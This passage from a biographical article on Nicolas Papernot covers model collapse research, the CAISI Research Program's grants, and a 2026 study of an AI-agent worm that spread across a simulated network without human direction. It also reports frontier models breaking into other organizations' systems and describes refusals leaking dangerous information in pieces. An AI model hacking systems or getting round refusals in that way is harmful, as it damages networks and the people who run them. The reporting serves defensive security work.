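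They define model collapse as a loss of quality over generations of models, each trained on data from the one before. Rare content disappears first. Suppose that one text in 1,000 is about a particular rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 texts to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it. Real models also introduce errors because they cannot represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect. In the later stage of collapse, the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data.

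The mathematics is clearest for a bell curve. Take *M* samples from a curve with variance σ², fit a new curve to them, sample from that, and repeat. Each fit moves the average by a random amount with variance σ²/*M*, and the errors add up, so after *n* generations the average has drifted by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\,(1+1+\dots+1)=\frac{n\,\sigma^2}{M}$$

in expected squared distance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the width of the curve also shrinks towards zero in the long run.

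To test language models, they took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write continuations of passages from those articles and trained the next generation on that text. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose from about 20 to 28. Given a prompt about church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

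That second result anticipates the main criticism of the study, that developers do not throw away their old data every time they train a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, responding to the first version of the study a few months before *Nature* published the final one. In their experiments, small language models got worse when each generation's synthetic data replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the real data and all earlier synthetic data.

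The bell curve shows why. If the data accumulate, the second generation's new samples are half of the total, the third generation's are a third, and so on. Each new error counts for less, and the drift becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots\right)\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

The error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first error, however many generations follow, whereas with replacement it would reach 100 times the first error after 100 generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same constant for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data.

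Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) went further in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. They counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that developers are unlikely to create, such as discarding all real data.

The two sides' results are compatible. Shumailov and colleagues are right about a closed loop, but keeping the real data breaks it, as their critics say. The critics' case is stronger as a forecast for large AI companies, which have archives of text from before chatbots and good reason to keep them. But it assumes that the training set can keep growing, which takes more computing with each generation, and that the archive contains the information the model needs. An archive from 2020 doesn't cover later events, and developers who want human writing about those events must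 find a way to tell it from AI output. A model's average error can also stay stable while its performance worsens for small groups. Sierra Wyllie, a student in the lab, studied that problem with Shumailov and Papernot in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), which is about how training on synthetic data amplifies bias.

### A conference and a run of honours

Research on attacking and protecting models had long been split between security conferences and machine learning conferences. Papernot organized workshops at both before co-founding the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). He co-chaired the programme of its first two meetings, in 2023 and 2024, and the scheme for verifiable unlearning appeared there in 2025. He is also programme co-chair for 2026 and 2027 of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, an older conference where the group presented SISA in 2021.

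His main honours since the move to Toronto are these:

| Year | Honour | Awarded by |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Outstanding paper award, with Thomas Steinke | ICLR |
| 2022 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation |
| 2022 | Early Researcher Award | Ontario Ministry of Colleges and Universities |
| 2023 | Member of the College of New Scholars, Artists and Scientists | Royal Society of Canada |
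| 2023 or 2024 | AI2050 Early Career Fellowship | Schmidt Sciences |
| 2024 | McCharles Prize for Early Career Research Distinction | University of Toronto |
| 2024 | Outstanding Early-Career Researcher Award | ACM SIGSAC, the security group of the Association for Computing Machinery |
| 2025 | Samsung AI Researcher of the Year | Samsung |
| 2025 | Steacie Prize, for a researcher in Canada aged 40 or under | E.W.R. Steacie Memorial Fund |
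| 2025–2027 | International Chair | Inria, the French national institute for computer science |

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, lists Papernot as a 2023 AI2050 fellow, but he and CIFAR give the year as 2024. The University of Toronto announced the fellowship on 13 May 2024, so he probably belongs to the 2023 group and the later date probably comes from the announcement. Papernot's homepage is the only source for the Samsung award. The university announced the 2025 Steacie Prize in January 2026. As of about April 2026, his homepage listed no award dated 2026.

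## Public roles in AI safety and cybersecurity, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 the Government of Canada announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which is separate from the US government body with the same initials. A month later CIFAR named Papernot and Catherine Régis co-directors of the institute's research arm, the CAISI Research Program. CIFAR runs the program independently with federal money. Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal who works on AI governance, human rights and health care.

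### Running the CAISI Research Program

The co-directors provide scientific leadership and chair the program's research council, according to Brooks (2024) in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*. The council meets monthly to set priorities and decide what to fund. It began with nine members besides the co-directors, mostly from CIFAR, the National Research Council and the three national AI institutes. The program's budget is 27 million Canadian dollars. The institute has no regulatory power, as Lowey (2025) noted in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

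When CIFAR asked the new co-directors what AI safety meant to them, they jointly answered that AI raises problems "at different time horizons" and that researchers have to deal with them if its uses are to benefit society. Papernot said his own group studies how algorithms perform in the worst case, when someone is trying to make them fail. He had learned this security researcher's approach at Penn State.

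By February 2025 Papernot and Régis had narrowed the program's scope. It would start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, and leave aside whether a far more intelligent AI might threaten humanity's survival. Papernot called safety "a prerequisite to being able to adopt AI", and Régis said that people would not use AI they thought unsafe. Their claim is more useful as advice than as a prediction, because hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots with well-known faults.

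The program announced four rounds of funding between June 2025 and March 2026:

| Announced | Projects | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | $100,000 each | Various, including privacy and AI agents |
| November 2025 | 2 | $700,000 each | Dialect bias; AI-generated content in courts |
| February 2026 | 4 | $165,000 each for one year | Alignment |
| March 2026 | 8 | Over $1 million in total | Social sciences and humanities |

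The Saskatchewan radio station CKOM reported that the first ten include a project led by Yoshua Bengio on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Another deals with models that memorize private information, a problem close to Papernot's work. The two larger awards went to teams that CIFAR calls Solution Networks, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. These twelve projects account for the $2.4 million that Davidson (2026) reported in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*.

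The February 2026 grants fund work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They are part of an international funding effort led by the UK AI Security Institute, and recipients also get computing resources and may get a second year of money, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). One recipient, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, studies failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If a model fails on one request in a million, a test with 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of finding no failures, but a service handling a billion requests would have about a thousand. Jiang plans to estimate such rates with statistical methods designed for rare events.

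Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts to misbehave after release. Zhijing Jin of Toronto applies game theory to groups of AI agents that work together. Yonatan Kahn, also of Toronto, uses simulated particle physics data to study how models learn, because researchers know exactly what that data contains.

These grants extended the program beyond its first priorities to questions such as whether a model might deceive the people who train it. The March round instead included projects on Indigenous governance of AI, political persuasion by chatbots, and patients who trust a chatbot too much because it seems to care (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

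By then the program had announced about $4.1 million, roughly 15% of its budget. By comparison, Amazon expected in early 2025 to invest about US$25 billion a quarter, mostly in AI for its cloud business. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the program's entire budget in under two hours. Papernot said at the time that even the federal government's $2 billion commitment to computing "is really just keeping us afloat".

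The national AI strategy of June 2026 promised the federal institute $50 million, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. A release from the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the government would expand its ability to carry out transparent evaluations of AI models. On 13 October, Canada and the United Kingdom recommitted their two institutes to working together and agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). A Canadian Press report from the same day, BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), described Papernot and Régis as the research program's co-leaders.

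### A worm in an isolated network

Papernot's best-known work of 2026 came from his CleverHans Lab, which tested whether small open-weight AI models could carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the smaller models need only a single graphics processor. Earlier researchers had dismissed these smaller models as too weak for such attacks. The lab doubted this and tested it with a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another.

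Conventional worms exploit a fixed list of flaws, so patching those flaws stops them. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months. The Toronto prototype used an open-weight model to select a different attack for each machine.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, reported the results on 2 June 2026. Papernot was the senior author, and the team included researchers from the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. They built an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Windows and Linux computers and devices such as printers and cameras. Each machine had at least one weakness common in real company networks. The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, with no human direction.

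In an average run, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Guan and colleagues also state that it took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 machines is only 70%. The higher figure seems to be the share of actively targeted machines that the worm took over, which is how The Hacker News, a security news site, reported it.

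These percentages do not predict what would happen at a real company. The Hacker News pointed out that the network was vulnerable by design and had no active defences. Only about 44% of individual attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded. Those failures hardly matter in an unguarded network, where the worm can keep trying for a week, but each one gives anyone monitoring a network another chance to notice the intruder.

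Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm would cost its owner almost nothing per new infection because it would run on its victims' computing power. In the main runs, however, the team supplied that power from a shared pool. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up its model on a captured machine in 68.8% of attempts. A real attack would depend on finding suitable machines and keeping control of them.

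The test may also have understated the danger, because the team deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and a criminal would have no reason to impose that limit.

### The decision to publish

Before releasing the study, the team consulted several university offices and told federal bodies about the threat. U of T Engineering News says the team consulted national science, security and defence bodies. The researchers asked for advice on releasing the work responsibly, and they say the discussions influenced how they contained the worm, what they published and who could access the code.

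The team withheld from the public version how it had organized the model's reasoning, which tools it had given the model and some details of the experiments. Only the team has the code. In June the university was setting up a process for vetted researchers to apply to see the code. The team also promised to release the test network, without the worm, so that others could test defences.

Papernot's main argument for publishing was that others were already working on such worms in secret, so the announcement would teach attackers little and give defenders time. Guan and colleagues add that people needed evidence before they would take small models seriously. An AI company can refuse dangerous requests or close an attacker's account, but it has no such control over a model running on someone else's computer. In November 2025 Anthropic said that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which its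 Claude model had done most of the work, but nobody could have cut off an open-weight model in that way.

One objection is that attackers benefit just from knowing that something works, even without instructions. How much they benefit depends on how much progress they had already made. The Hacker News cited some evidence for Papernot's position, including a May 2026 Google report that a criminal group had probably used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. Withholding the code also prevents outsiders from fully checking or repeating the experiment.

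The Hacker News took the threat seriously despite the limits of the test. It advised companies to isolate machines with powerful graphics processors, fix newly announced flaws quickly and replace passwords that might have leaked. Papernot had warned that every device connected to the internet was now a potential target. A commenter on Schneier (2026), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, replied that this had always been true, though the mention of AI might make people pay attention.

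Papernot said that solutions would involve making more open-source models available, in all sizes, and more transparency from the companies that build the most powerful ones. The study could also support the opposite conclusion, that open-weight models should be restricted, since nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it. Defenders can use open models too, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and repair weaknesses. Whether open models help more than they harm depends on whether defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, which the experiment did not test.

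### Independent testing and proof

By September 2026 Papernot was putting less stress on the novelty of the threat. He said in an interview that AI was "exposing how weak our existing cybersecurity already is" (Pinto, 2026, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*). He reasoned that many systems have just enough protection to make attacking them not worth the trouble, and that AI lowers the cost of an attack. For example, if breaking into a small clinic's network takes a skilled person a week and earns a few hundred dollars, few criminals would bother. If software can do it for almost nothing, the clinic becomes a worthwhile target, although its security is no worse than before.

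He therefore wants organizations to start with basic measures, such as stronger authentication and better protection of critical systems, which he thinks would be easier than waiting for a sophisticated AI defence. In June he had also advised ordinary users to install updates, choose strong passwords and turn on multifactor authentication. The worm study partly supports him, because the team had filled its network with common weaknesses. But the study did not test a well-kept network for comparison, so it does not show how much these measures would have helped.

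Papernot also argued that universities should test powerful models before public release. Universities could try to break a model's safeguards in a contained environment and publish what they find. Companies would gain credibility that they cannot give themselves, and governments would have results they could rely on.

Universities would still need the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and enough computing power to do it well. Independence can also be hard to judge. In about April 2026, for example, Papernot's homepage still mentioned time spent at Google DeepMind.

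In the longer term, he aims to make trust less necessary. The AI2050 fellowship supports his work on what Schmidt Sciences calls verifiable AI treaties, agreements whose signatories could check each other's compliance. It is not yet possible to audit AI systems on the scale that international regulation needs, and the project aims to make it possible by combining AI and cryptography.

Suppose a treaty requires models to refuse 99% of the requests on an agreed list of dangerous ones. A developer would publish a fingerprint of its model, which is a short code computed from the weights. If the weights changed, the fingerprint would too. The developer would then run the test and produce a mathematical proof that the model with this fingerprint had passed. Inspectors in another country could check the proof without seeing the weights, so the developer would keep its trade secrets. Users could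 later ask for proof that the model answering them had the same fingerprint.

Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. In February 2025, Papernot presented cryptography as a way to make developers, rather than regulators and the public, bear the cost of testing. In September 2026, he conceded that the methods were still "too expensive to implement at scale". Until the methods become cheaper, he sees independent evaluation and clearer testing methods as the way to close the gap.

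Even with more efficient proofs, governments would still have to agree on what to test. A model could pass the refusal test and remain dangerous if its permitted answers revealed, in pieces, the information it refused to give directly. Papernot and colleagues studied this kind of leakage in a 2024 paper, which Schmidt Sciences lists among the results of the AI2050 project.

### The October 2026 letter and other posts

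Over the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. In response, 420 scientists, including Papernot and Régis, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). BNN Bloomberg named both Papernot and Régis in its report. Varun Chandrasekaran, who had worked on unlearning in Papernot's lab, and Yarin Gal, a co-author of the model collapse study, also signed.

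The signatories wrote that one could blame the incidents on poor alignment or careless security, and that developers needed to improve both. They asked organizations to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet by default. They also proposed an international body to set standards for containing models and to record failures, which developers would have to report and eventually make public. They did not specify who would compel a company to report.

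Papernot's International Chair at Inria and his post as programme co-chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy both run into 2027. Programme chairs oversee the reviewers who decide which papers the conference accepts.
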